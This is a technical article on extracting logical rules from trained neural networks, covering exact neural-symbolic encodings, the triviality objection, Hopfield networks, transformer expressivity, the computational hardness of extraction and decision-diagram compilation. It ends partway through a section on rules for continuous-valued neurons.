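# Rule Extraction from Trained Neural Networks: Approximate Knowledge Bases Where Exact Translation Fails

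## Neural networks, logic and knowledge bases

Rule extraction produces a set of logical rules that describe how a trained neural network behaves. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network may work very well, but nobody can tell from the numbers why it gives one answer and not another. Rules are easier to deal with because an engineer can read one, such as "if the pressure is low and the valve is open, then the pump has failed", check it against what she knows about pumps, and discard it if it is wrong.

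*Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1994) gives several reasons for extracting rules from trained networks. Rules help people understand what a network has learned, and they make any scientifically interesting findings explicit. They can also explain the network's later decisions, or be used in another program, such as a planner, that cannot use raw weights. These uses all require a way to connect the numbers in a network with statements in a logic.

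### Neurons, states and updates

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, and connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the value passing along it, and each neuron has a further number of its own, the bias. A neuron's new value is the weighted sum of the values feeding into it, plus the bias, put through a fixed function g:

x′ = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

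The simplest choice for g is the step function, which gives 1 if the total is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The neuron is then either on or off, and the bias sets how much input is needed to turn it on. For example, with all weights at 1 and a bias of −2, at least two incoming neurons must be on. Networks that learn by gradual adjustment need a function that responds to small changes. A common one is the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative total with 0.

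The network state is the list of activation values of all neurons at one moment. A network of four on/off neurons has sixteen possible states. An update applies the formula to every neuron at once, using the old values, and produces a new state. A state is stable if an update leaves it unchanged.

Some networks never reach a stable state. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022), in *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*, describe three neurons in a ring, each of which copies the value of the one before it. If only the first neuron is on at the start, its value of 1 passes around the ring forever.

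A feed-forward network, one whose connections form no loops, always reaches a stable state. The neurons in its first layer receive no input from other neurons, so their biases alone determine their values, which stop changing after one update. The second layer depends only on the first, so it stops changing after the second update. By the same argument, a network with k layers stops changing after k updates.

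A network run in this way does not retain its initial input. To classify an example with a feed-forward network, people clamp the first layer, meaning they hold the input neurons at the example's values and let only the other layers update. The output layer then settles on the network's answer. Work on rule extraction uses both ways of running a network, and it matters which one a given result is based on.

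### Atoms, interpretations and logical models

Logic starts from atoms, which are statements it does not break down further, such as "the valve is open", and which are usually written as single letters. A literal is an atom (A) or its negation (not A). Words like "and", "or" and "if" combine literals into longer sentences, and a knowledge base is a set of such sentences. Most sentences in this field are rules, which logic programmers write with the conclusion first, so that C ← A means "C if A". A rule with no conditions is a fact.

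A string of letters is neither true nor false without further information about the letters, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* calls an "interpretation". In the simple logic needed here, an interpretation assigns true or false to every atom. A logical model of a knowledge base is an interpretation that makes every sentence in it true.

A knowledge base with the rules C ← A and C ← B and the fact A has three atoms, and so eight interpretations. The fact rules out the four in which A is false, and C ← A rules out the two remaining ones in which C is false. The rule C ← B excludes nothing more. That leaves two logical models. A and C are true in both, and B is true in only one.

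A knowledge base entails a sentence if the sentence is true in every logical model of the knowledge base. This one entails C, although C is not one of its facts. It entails neither B nor not B.

Logic programming, which runs sets of rules as programs, usually adopts the closed-world assumption that an atom is false if the rules give no way to derive it. As Odense (2019) explains in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, a program whose conditions contain no negations has exactly one smallest logical model, the one that makes as few atoms true as possible. One can find it by starting with every atom false, making true exactly those atoms that some rule supports, and repeating that step until nothing changes. In the example, the first round makes A true, the second adds C, and B stays false.

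Machine-learning researchers use "model" for the trained network itself, as in "language model", whereas logicians use it for an interpretation that makes certain sentences true. Papers that deal with both fields can use the word in both senses. Odense also needs a third sense, for any interpretation, whether or not it makes a particular sentence true. Writing "logical model" for the logicians' sense and "network" for the trained network avoids most of the confusion.

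### A small network worked through

Odense and d'Avila Garcez use a network of four neurons that corresponds to the knowledge base above as their opening example. Neurons A and B feed a neuron h, and h feeds C. All three connections have weight 1, and all four neurons use the step function. The bias of A is 1 and the other three biases are −1. Neurons A, B and C each stand for the atom of the same name, with "on" meaning true. Neuron h is hidden. It stands for no atom and only passes activity along.

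Suppose the network starts in the state (A, B, h, C) = (0, 1, 0, 1), so that A is false while B and C are true.

| | A | B | h | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After one update | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After two updates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After three updates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first update, A and B receive no input, so A's bias of 1 turns it on and B's bias of −1 turns it off. The sum for h is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, which is just enough to turn it on. C uses the old value of h, so its sum is 0 − 1 = −1 and it turns off. In the second update, A stays on and B stays off. The sum for h is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so it stays on, and the sum for C is now 1 − 1 = 0, so it turns back on. A third update changes nothing.

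In the stable state, A and C are true and B is false, which is the smallest logical model of the knowledge base. After the first update, A is true but C is still false. This appears to violate the rule C ← A, but only because activity from A needs two updates to reach C. In a network like this, therefore, only the stable states have logical meaning.

The network is feed-forward and has three layers, so it reaches (1, 0, 1, 1) within three updates from any of its sixteen states. The knowledge base's other logical model, in which B is also true, is not a stable state of the network because B's bias always turns B off.

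McCulloch and Pitts showed in 1943 that threshold units can compute "and", "or" and "not" with suitable weights. Bader and Hitzler's *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration* describes a general construction for translating logic programs into networks, which Hölldobler and Kalinke published in 1994. Each atom gets one neuron in the input layer and one in the output layer, and each rule gets a hidden neuron that activates when all the rule's conditions hold. If the outputs are connected back to the inputs, then for suitable programs the network settles in a state that corresponds to a logical model.

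### Three forms of rule

The plainest kind of rule is the conjunctive rule, whose conclusion holds when all its listed conditions hold:

*If B and C and not D, then A.*

When several conjunctive rules have the same conclusion, as C ← A and C ← B do above, the conclusion follows if the conditions of any one rule hold.

An M-of-N rule asks for less. Its conclusion holds when at least M of its N listed conditions hold, and Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, offer this example:

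*If 3 of {B, C, D, not E}, then A.*

A 3-of-4 rule is equivalent to four conjunctive rules, one for each way of picking three of the four conditions. An M-of-N rule is an ordinary conjunctive rule when M equals N, and an "or" of its conditions when M is 1.

M-of-N rules suit neural networks because a neuron with a step function works much like one. If every incoming connection has a weight of 1 and the bias is −M, the neuron turns on exactly when at least M of its inputs are on. The hidden neuron h in the small network is a 1-of-{A, B} rule. Each negated condition needs a weight of −1 and raises the bias by 1, so the example from Towell and Shavlik corresponds to weights of 1, 1, 1 and −1 and a bias of −2. Odense calls the M-of-N rule a "weightless perceptron" (a perceptron is the simplest trainable network of threshold neurons).

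A single M-of-N rule, like a single neuron, cannot express "exactly one of A and B", though rules stacked in layers can. A rule can also be short but hard to follow. Odense doubts that anyone would readily understand a 37-of-106 rule, and rewriting it as conjunctive rules would hardly help, since there would be more than 10²⁸ of them.

The third form, the decision tree, arranges its conditions as a series of questions:

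*Is B true? If not, conclude not A. If so, is C true? If so, conclude A, and otherwise not A.*

Each path from the first question to a conclusion amounts to a conjunctive rule, so this tree contains three: A if B and C, not A if B and not C, and not A if not B. Any input follows exactly one path, so the rules cannot contradict each other. The tree and the list of rules are logically equivalent, but people generally find the tree easier to follow.

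### From expert systems to rule extraction

Interest in extracting rules from neural networks came from the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that gave advice in a narrow field by applying a knowledge base of if-then rules. Their builders usually obtained the rules by interviewing specialists. Some of these programs worked well. *A Connectionist Expert System that Actually Works* (1988) mentions one called THEO, which had about 700 rules and forecast as well as a skilled human using the same methods. The hardest part was writing the rules. Specialists often cannot explain what they do, and when the data are noisy or several measurements partly repeat each other, it is hard to say what the right rule would be.

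Stephen Gallant proposed training a network on examples instead of interviewing experts. *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (Gallant, 1987) builds on a program called MACIE, whose knowledge base is a network stored as a table of whole-number weights. MACIE draws conclusions from incomplete information and asks the user for whatever else it needs. It also justifies its conclusions with if-then rules "even though there are no such rules in the knowledge base", which Gallant found amusing.

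A small example from the same paper illustrates how this is possible. It has three candidate diagnoses, G1 to G3, and three yes-or-no inputs, V1 to V3, which count as +1 for true and −1 for false. The diagnosis with the highest weighted sum wins. The user has reported only that V2 is true, which puts G3 at 4 and G2 at −3. The two unknown inputs can narrow that gap of 7 by at most 2, so MACIE can reject G2 without further input. It then prompts the user for V3. If V3 is true, G1 wins whatever the value of V1, which amounts to the conjunctive rule "if V2 and V3, then G1".

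Gallant's main demonstration was a made-up lemonade factory with eight unreliable gauges and nine possible verdicts, including one that nothing was wrong. The trained network scored about 810 out of 1,000 on simulated readings, against 513 for always giving the most frequent verdict. It could also diagnose a fault in the hydrogen supply when both hydrogen gauges read normal, if the other gauges showed the pattern of such a fault. A handwritten rule would probably have used only the hydrogen gauges. Because the data are artificial, the score is weak evidence of how well the network would diagnose real faults, but the example shows why someone might prefer a trained network to a list of handwritten rules and still want rules at the end.

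Gallant's scheme only extracts rules from a network. Towell and Shavlik also insert rules, and their method has three steps. First, they insert specialists' beliefs, which may be incomplete or partly wrong, into a network. Each conclusion gets a neuron, with large weights on the connections from its conditions. Connections from other neurons get small weights, so that training can add conditions the specialists overlooked. Second, ordinary training on examples adjusts all the weights, and with them the rules. Third, they extract the corrected rules from the trained network.

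*Neural-Symbolic Computing* (d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues, 2019) describes KBANN, the program they used for the first step, as the first system that allowed both learning from background knowledge and extracting knowledge from the network afterwards. Bader and Hitzler call this sequence the neural-symbolic learning cycle, since the extracted rules can start another round.

Researchers often study one part of the cycle without the others. As Shavlik points out, the network at the extraction stage need not have started from rules, and ordinary networks, trained from scratch on data, most need explaining. They are also harder to interpret than networks built from rules, in which many neurons start with names that still fit after training if their meanings do not shift too far. Towell and Shavlik thought that, even with this advantage, extraction was possibly the most difficult of the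 three steps.

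## When a knowledge base matches a network exactly

The small network in the last section settles into a state that corresponds to a logical model of its knowledge base. Whether the network matches the knowledge base depends on how we map states to interpretations, which states count, and how much of the knowledge base the network has to reproduce. Odense specified these in a general definition in 2019, and Odense and d'Avila Garcez revised it in 2022. Rule extraction relaxes this definition, so it helps to know the full version first.

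### From states to logical models

The definition starts with an encoding function, a chosen mapping from each network state to a set of interpretations. In the small network, a state with neuron A on maps to interpretations in which A is true. The mapping ignores hidden neurons, so two states that differ only in h map to the same set. A set can contain several interpretations because a state may leave some atoms open. If the language also has an atom D that no neuron represents, every state maps to at least two interpretations, one with D true and one with D false.

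Only long-run states count, meaning states that the network, from at least one starting point, keeps returning to however long it runs. These include stable states, which the network never leaves, and every state on a cycle. For neurons with continuous values, the definition also includes states that the network approaches ever more closely without reaching. It excludes states that the network only passes through on the way, such as the one in which A was on and C was still off.

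One also has to decide how many updates make up a single step. If three updates count as one step in the ring of three neurons that pass a value around forever, every neuron is back at its old value when the step ends, so every state is stable.

Next, an aggregation function combines the interpretations from all the long-run states into one set. This function is usually the union, which includes every interpretation that some long-run state represents. The union suits networks in which each state determines the truth of every relevant atom. If each state contains only part of the information, the intersection is better because it keeps only the interpretations that fit all the long-run states.

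Call the resulting set M(N), for the network N, and let M(L) be the set of logical models of a knowledge base L. The network is a neural model of L if M(N) is not empty and

M(N) ⊆ M(L)

In other words, every interpretation that the network ends up representing makes all of L true. The condition that M(N) is not empty matters when the aggregation is an intersection. If the long-run states contradict each other, the intersection is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so without this condition such a network would be a neural model of every knowledge base.

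An exact encoding must also meet a second requirement, that whatever holds throughout M(N) already follows from L. For every other knowledge base L′,

L entails L′ if and only if M(N) ⊆ M(L′)

The simplest way to meet both requirements is for M(N) and M(L) to be the same set, and with finitely many on/off atoms it is the only way. Equality may be impossible in first-order logic, which allows statements about all objects of some kind. If a first-order knowledge base has an infinite logical model, it also has models of every larger size, which are too many to form a set. The definition therefore requires only enough of them to determine what L entails.

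The small network meets only one of the two requirements under ordinary logic, but both under the closed-world assumption. Its only long-run state is a logical model of its knowledge base, so the network is a neural model. But that state also satisfies "not B", which the knowledge base does not entail in ordinary logic, so the encoding is not exact. Under the closed-world assumption, the knowledge base does entail "not B", so the encoding is exact.

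### Two neurons that never settle

Odense and d'Avila Garcez illustrate the definition with a network of just two neurons, A and B. Each has a bias of 2, a connection to itself with weight −1, and a connection from the other neuron with weight −1.5:

A′ = step(2 − A − 1.5B)

B′ = step(2 − B − 1.5A)

If both neurons are off, both sums are 2 and both neurons turn on. If both are on, both sums are 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and both turn off. If only one is on, its sum is 1 and the other's is 0.5, so both are on after the update.

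| State (A, B) | Next state | A if and only if B | If A then B | If B then A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | true | true | true |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | false | true | false |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | false | false | true |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | true | true | true |

The network has no stable state because, from any start, it ends up alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1). These two long-run states are the only logical models of "A if and only if B", so the network encodes that sentence exactly. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare this behaviour to the Necker cube, a line drawing that can validly be seen as extending either outward or inward. The viewer's perception switches between the two.

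Both long-run states also satisfy "if A then B", so the network is a neural model of that sentence too. The network does not encode the sentence exactly, because the sentence has a third logical model, with A false and B true, that the network never returns to. The long-run states therefore also satisfy "if B then A", which "if A then B" does not entail. An engineer who extracted only "if A then B" would have a true rule about the network but would miss the converse. The network is not even a neural model of "A and B", because the state (0, 0) violates it.

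A network can trivially be a neural model of a knowledge base. Every interpretation satisfies an empty knowledge base, so both networks above are neural models of it.

A knowledge base that matches a network exactly captures which states recur, but not how the network moves between states. Suppose all four weights in the two-neuron network are 1 and both biases are −2. Each neuron then turns on only if both were on at the previous step, so (0, 0) and (1, 1) are stable and the two mixed states lead to (0, 0). This network always settles into a stable state, while the other network alternates forever, yet both exactly encode "A if and only if B".

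### Neural and symbolic, semantic and syntactic

Under the same definition, a network built to encode a given knowledge base exactly is a neural encoding, and a knowledge base that a given network encodes exactly is a symbolic encoding. Odense calls a logic and a class of networks equivalent if every knowledge base in the logic has a neural encoding in the class and every network in the class has a symbolic encoding in the logic. Rule extraction also starts from a network, but the network need not be a neural model of the extracted knowledge base, so researchers measure fidelity, which is how closely the two agree.

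In all these examples, a network state stands for one or more interpretations, which makes the encodings semantic. In a syntactic encoding, a state stands for a set of sentences and an update stands for a step of deduction. The network must reach only sentences that the logic can derive from the starting sentences, and for an exact match it must eventually reach all of them.

Odense proves that feed-forward networks of on/off neurons have an exact syntactic encoding in propositional logic, the logic of atoms joined by "and", "or" and "not". The proof uses one rule for each neuron and each combination of its inputs. For the small network, the rules include "H if A and not B" and "C if H", where H is a new atom for the hidden neuron. Neurons without inputs give facts, here "A" and "not B". A neuron's value is supported if it agrees with a fact or with the conclusion of a rule whose conditions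 are all supported. Each state then represents the rules, the supported values and their immediate consequences.

The run traced in the last section began at (A, B, h, C) = (0, 1, 0, 1), where no value has support. After the first update, A, H and not B have support, but the value of C does not. After the second update, C follows from H. In this encoding, the state after the first update, which seemed to violate the rule C ← A, is an unfinished deduction.

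Odense argues that neural networks will need syntactic encodings to handle full first-order logic, because first-order knowledge bases can have far more logical models than a network has states. But most work in the field uses semantic encodings.

### The triviality objection

The definition so far does not limit the choice of encoding function, and this is a serious problem. The small network settles into (1, 0, 1, 1) from every start. If we map that state to all the logical models of the rules of chess, the network exactly encodes the rules of chess. The same method works for any other consistent knowledge base. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the same point about physical systems in general, arguing that one can pair the states of any physical system with those of any automaton (an abstract machine with states and fixed transitions) so that the system counts as running the automaton.

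Odense's 2019 definition requires the mapping to be injective, meaning that no two states that differ in a relevant way may share an interpretation. This rules out sending every state to the same interpretation, but it is not enough. In the alternating two-neuron network, suppose we map (0, 0) to "A true, B false" and (1, 1) to "A false, B true", and give the two mixed states the remaining interpretations. This mapping is injective, but the network now encodes "exactly one of A and B", the negation of what it encoded before.

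The problem also turns up in research on language models. In causal abstraction, researchers test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm by looking for a mapping between the network's internal activity and the algorithm's variables under which changing one has the same effect as changing the other. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a mapping exists between any network and any algorithm.

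Sutter and colleagues fitted flexible mappings to language models with random weights. The task was to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. The mappings predicted with 100% accuracy how swapping pieces of internal activity would change the answer. Since the networks could not do the task, the success must have come from the mappings. They also found that simpler mappings were enough as training went on, which suggests that the complexity of the mapping is evidence about what a network has learned.

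The usual reply to Putnam is to restrict the mapping. Under the most common restriction, each atom depends on a single neuron that no other atom uses, and the same rule turns every neuron's value into a truth value. The reversed mapping above then becomes impossible, because (1, 1) must give A and B the same truth value. But the restriction also means that a knowledge base with n atoms needs at least n neurons, and that one whose logical models involve infinitely many atoms has no exact encoding.

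A looser restriction allows distributed patterns, in which some neurons determine which atoms the state is about and others give their truth values. Odense and d'Avila Garcez describe a network of four neurons. The first two encode one of four objects: 11 is a, 10 is b, 01 is c and 00 is d. The last two record whether the object has properties R₁ and R₂, respectively. The first two neurons keep their starting values, and the last two turn on if at least one of the first two is on. There are four long-run states, one for each object, and each gives the truth values of only two of the eight atoms. The aggregation here has to be an intersection. The only interpretation that fits all four states is the one where a, b and c have both properties and d has neither. It is also the only logical model of the knowledge base "an object has R₁ if and only if it has R₂; a, b and c have R₁; d does not",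 so the match is exact, with four neurons covering eight atoms.

Most researchers in causal abstraction allow only linear mappings, to which the triviality result does not apply. But there is good evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear mapping would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much non-linearity to allow. So restricting the mapping makes a match informative if there are independent grounds for that mapping, but it does not refute Putnam.

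Rule extraction often has such grounds for input and output neurons, because an input neuron stands for a measured feature and an output neuron for a class. The objection therefore has little force against rules that mention only inputs and outputs, but more against rules about hidden neurons. Sutter and colleagues' definitions already tie the first layer to the algorithm's inputs and the last layer to its outputs, but the freedom in the layers between is still enough to make the result trivial.

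### Binary networks and propositional logic

The most straightforward exact match is between propositional logic and stable binary networks, whose neurons are on or off and which always settle into a stable state. To find a knowledge base for such a network, Odense lists its stable states. Each one becomes a conjunction with one literal per neuron, A if the neuron is on and not A if it is off, and the word "or" joins the conjunctions. For the two-neuron network that comes to rest, the result is

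(A and B) or (not A and not B)

An interpretation makes this sentence true exactly when it corresponds to one of the listed states, so the logical models match the long-run states. The method also works for neurons with any finite number of values, if each possible value of each neuron gets its own atom.

Odense calls this encoding "somewhat trivial". It lists outcomes more than it explains them, and writing it down requires first finding every stable state. Some narrower classes of network match narrower kinds of rule. For example, feed-forward binary networks with only positive weights match Horn clauses (rules without negations) that contain no loops.

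In the other direction, from a knowledge base to a network, Odense uses a construction for another logic, and that construction requires an extra condition.

### Hopfield networks and penalty logic

A Hopfield network has on/off neurons, no connections from a neuron to itself, and the same weight in both directions between any two neurons. Its neurons update one at a time. Every state has an energy, a number calculated from the weights and biases, and no update can raise it. The network settles when no change to a single neuron would lower the energy, so its stable states are local minima of the energy.

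The matching logic is penalty logic, in which each sentence has a penalty for violating it. Odense gives this example:

10: A and B

5: not A or not B

2: B

The first two sentences contradict each other, so the knowledge base has no models in ordinary logic. Penalty logic instead adds up the penalties of the sentences that an interpretation violates. The total is 5 when A and B are both true, 10 when only B is true, and 12 for each of the other two interpretations. In penalty logic, the models are the interpretations with the lowest total, so the only model here makes both atoms true.

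Gadi Pinkas showed in 1995 that every Hopfield network has a penalty-logic knowledge base that ranks interpretations just as the network's energy ranks its states. He also showed that every such knowledge base has a matching network, though the network may need hidden neurons. The states of lowest energy correspond to the logical models, but a Hopfield network does not always reach them.

Suppose two neurons have a connection of weight 3 and biases of −1. The energy is A + B − 3AB, and the corresponding knowledge base is

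3: A and B

1: not A

1: not B

The knowledge base has only one logical model, which makes A and B true at a cost of 2. The matching state (1, 1) has an energy of −1. The state (0, 0) has an energy of 0, and turning on either neuron alone would raise it to 1. A network that starts with both neurons off therefore stays in that state, even though it is not a logical model. The network is not even a neural model of its own knowledge base. Listing the network's stable states still gives an exact encoding in ordinary propositional logic, again "A if and only if B".

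Updating one neuron at a time also matters. If both neurons updated together, a network starting at (1, 0) would alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1) forever.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez therefore state the exact match only for Hopfield networks that always reach a global minimum, a state with the lowest possible energy. They mention that simulated annealing, which adds random changes and gradually reduces them, can guarantee this. Odense's earlier argument from propositional knowledge bases to networks uses Pinkas's construction and treats every minimum as a logical model, so it needs the same condition. It also needs a consistent knowledge base, since a contradictory one has no logical models for a network to settle on.

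### Transformers and majority logic

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their main operation is attention, in which each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) studied transformers that answer yes or no about a string. They proved that for each one, a sentence of first-order logic with majority quantifiers gives the same answer on strings of any length.

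Ordinary first-order logic has the quantifiers "for all positions" and "for some position". A majority quantifier adds "for at least half of the positions". The three together can pick out the strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's:

*At least half of the positions hold an a, at least half hold a b, and no b comes before an a.*

Odense and d'Avila Garcez turn this into an exact encoding by using the input string as the interpretation. They add an atom for the network's answer, say "accepted", so that the knowledge base becomes "accepted if and only if the sentence is true of the string". They state the result for transformers in general, but Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem applies only to log-precision transformers, in which the number of bits per value grows no faster than the logarithm of the string's length.

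Precision matters because spreading attention evenly over n positions gives each a weight of 1/n. With a fixed number of bits, that weight rounds to zero once the string is long enough. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) shows that fixed-precision transformers can recognize only languages definable in a weaker logic based on counting, which cannot define the set of strings made of n zeros followed by n ones. In practice, the limit may matter only for very long strings. Merrill and Sabharwal calculated that standard 16-bit numbers allow even attention over about 10⁸ tokens, although 8-bit numbers allow only about 2,048.

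Their theorem also runs in one direction only. Every log-precision transformer has an equivalent sentence, but they believed that many sentences have no equivalent transformer. Three years later Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved both directions for an idealised kind of transformer. It divides its attention equally among the highest-scoring positions, and it receives extra blank tokens after the input, which act as storage. A sentence with k variables needs about nᵏ blank tokens for a string of length n, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. Real transformers can approximate this kind of attention only on strings up to a fixed length.

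Neither result covers a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 proof fails once the network's output becomes part of its input. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) report in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that transformers with intermediate steps are strictly more powerful than those without, and that most current language models use such steps.

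## Why exact translation is usually out of reach for real networks

Most of the exact matches in the last section come from tiny networks or from networks designed to fit a knowledge base. Designing a network to fit rules is much easier than finding rules that fit a trained network. The designer can choose the neurons, connections and weights, and any of the many networks that fit the rules will do. When the network is already trained, the rules have to describe whatever training produced, including the parts nobody wanted.

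Recent systems still show this asymmetry. *Editable XAI* (2026) converts a user's decision tree into a network exactly, with a pair of neurons for each question in the tree, one for "true" and one for "false", but its method for turning a network into a tree is approximate. Odense applies a different standard to each direction for the same reason. He considers a translation from logic to a network significant only if it is exact, but expects an exact translation of a trained network to be too complicated to be very useful.

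In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) describes an ideal set of extracted rules as one that is always correct, covers every input, contains only a few short rules, and can be found by an efficient algorithm. Exactness requires only correctness and coverage. Exact translation becomes difficult when the rules should also be short and easy to find.

### Searching for rules

A feed-forward network with n clamped on/off inputs and one on/off output has 2ⁿ input patterns. A conjunctive rule can include each input, include its negation or leave it out, so there are 3ⁿ possible conjunctions. There are even more M-of-N conditions, 2n × 3ⁿ⁻¹ in total, because each list of N literals allows N values of M.

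| Inputs | Input patterns | Conjunctions | M-of-N conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 216 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3,486,784,401 | 46,490,458,680 |
| 256 | about 10⁷⁷ | about 10¹²² | about 10¹²⁴ |

An exhaustive search is manageable with 20 inputs. A computer can run a small network on all of the roughly one million input patterns in seconds, and it can check the 3.5 billion conjunctions given more time. But even a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 inputs, which is far too many to check every pattern.

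*On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) shows that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases, and that extracting them directly from the data often is too. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that people have failed to solve quickly, so most computer scientists believe that no method, however clever, is fast in every case.

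Finding the smallest exact set of rules for a network is NP-hard. We can represent a propositional formula made of clauses that must all hold, such as "A or B or not C", as a network with one hidden neuron per clause, which turns on when the clause is true, and an output neuron that turns on when all the hidden neurons are on. If no assignment of truth values makes the formula true, the output never turns on and the smallest set of rules for "output on" is empty; otherwise the set needs at least one rule. A fast method for finding the smallest set would therefore also be a fast test of whether a formula can be true, which is the best-known NP-hard problem. Wurm proved that even checking a single proposed rule is hard in a closely related sense.

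These are worst-case results. Training isn't designed to encode difficult formulas, so the networks it produces may be much easier to describe. Learning rules directly from data is also a hard problem, yet people do it routinely by accepting good rules instead of the best ones. The argument above also assumes that we want the smallest set of rules. If any exact set will do, and the network has few enough inputs, a program can run the network on every combination of input values and record the outputs.

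### The size of an exact description

That procedure gives a lookup table with one conjunctive rule for each input pattern that turns the output on, and each rule has a condition on every one of the n inputs. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026) uses the same construction as a step in a proof, where the table's length doesn't matter. The table is useless as an explanation because with 20 inputs it can run to a million rules of 20 conditions each, and it doesn't show what input patterns with the same output have in common.

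Sometimes one can merge rules. If "A and B" and "A and not B" both turn the output on, then "A" alone can replace them. But some networks allow no merging. Suppose a network has 20 inputs and its output is on exactly when an odd number of them are on. Changing any one input changes the output, so every correct rule has to mention all 20 inputs. There are 524,288 patterns with an odd number of inputs on, and each needs its own rule.

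A small network with 20 hidden neurons can compute this function. Hidden neuron j turns on if at least j inputs are on. The output neuron has a bias of −1, and its incoming weights alternate between 1 and −1. If three inputs are on, the first three hidden neurons contribute 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which is just enough to turn the output on. If four are on, the contributions cancel and the output stays off. The network has 420 weights and 21 biases.

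However, the half a million rules are needed only in a flat list of conjunctive rules. Each hidden neuron can also be written as a j-of-20 rule, which gives 20 rules with conclusions H₁ to H₂₀. We then add ten conjunctive rules: "output if H₁ and not H₂", "output if H₃ and not H₄", and so on. These 30 rules in two layers match the network exactly, so an exact description need not be a lookup table, at least for a network with weights this regular. Trained networks have irregular weights, and it takes experiments to find out how compactly rules can describe them.

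### Compiling networks into decision diagrams

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, did such experiments on networks with on/off neurons. They first replace each neuron with an exact logical description. One of their examples is a neuron that turns on when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

If C is off, either A or B is enough. If C is on, both A and B must be on. This is the same as the rule 2-of-{A, B, not C}, so the exact values of the weights make no difference for this neuron.

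The next step is to combine the neurons' descriptions into one decision diagram for the whole network. A decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches can rejoin, so it needs only one copy of any part that several branches share. In the most common kind, each node tests one input, and the inputs come in the same order on every path. For the odd-number function with 20 inputs, a tree has more than a million leaves. A diagram only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even, which takes 39 nodes and two endpoints. Shi and colleagues used a more compact type, the sentential decision diagram, which can branch on logical sentences as well as on single inputs.

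Their networks distinguish two handwritten digits in images of 16 by 16 black or white pixels. The 256 inputs feed a layer of 49 neurons, which feeds a layer of 9, which feeds the output.

| Task | Accuracy | Nodes in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 98.74% | 5,900 |
| 1 or 2, first network | 98.18% | 1,298 |
| 1 or 2, second network | 96.93% | 203 |

A lookup table for any of these networks would have to cover about 10⁷⁷ input patterns, so a diagram with 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges is strong evidence that an exact translation need not be enormous. Nobody would want to read a diagram of that size, but a program can use it to quickly answer questions that would be impractical to answer by running the network.

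Shi and colleagues took an image of a 0 and looked for the smallest set of pixels that guarantees the network's answer. They found three pixels, all white, so "If these three pixels are white, the answer is 0" is an exact conjunctive rule that holds whatever the other 253 pixels are. They then filled in the other pixels to make an image that looks like a 1 but that the network still classifies as a 0. They also calculated, over all possible images, how many pixels one has to flip on average to change the answer between 1 and 2. The average was 11.77 for the first network and only 3.62 for the second, although their accuracies are close.

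There are two reasons not to expect the same from larger networks. Each neuron in the digit networks has few inputs (nine at most, judging by the layout), which keeps its description small, and compiling even a single neuron is NP-hard in general. When Shi and colleagues trained one neuron on all 256 pixels to tell 0 from 1, its diagram grew exponentially with the number of digits they kept in the weights. The neuron was about 97.8% accurate with one digit and 98.6% with two, but with five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. Rounding to two digits loses little accuracy here, but the diagram then describes the rounded neuron, not the original.

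Shi and colleagues trained the digit networks with smooth neurons and switched to step functions afterwards, so the diagrams are exact only for the altered networks.

Compilation takes a lot of computation even without a neural network. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), which is about compiling logical formulas, gives exponential growth as the reason for approximating. It mentions one method that uses only a limited number of a formula's logical models and yields guaranteed lower and upper bounds, which is a useful compromise but not an exact translation.

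### Continuous values

Most networks in use have neurons with continuous values, which make exact translation hard even for a single neuron. Suppose a neuron has two inputs between 0 and 1 and is on when x₁ + x₂ is at least 1. The possible inputs form a square, and the neuron is on along and above the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The most readable rules use interval conditions, such as "x₁ is at least 0.3", which can only cut the square horizontally and vertically, not along the diagonal.

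Suppose we split each input into k equal intervals, which turns the square into a k-by-k grid. Most cells lie entirely on one side of the diagonal, and the rules can get those right. The diagonal cuts the other k cells in half, so whichever answer the rules give for such a cell, they are wrong on half of it. Each cell has an area of 1/k², so the total area of disagreement is k × 1/(2k²), and the share of the square on which the rules agree with the unit is

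fidelity = 1 − 1/(2k)

If we count the divided cells as "on", k rules are enough. For k = 4 they are:

*If x₂ is at least 0.75, then on.*

*If x₁ is at least 0.25 and x₂ is at least 0.5, then on.*

*If x₁ is at least 0.5 and x₂ is at least 0.25, then on.*

*If x₁ is at least 0.75, then on.*

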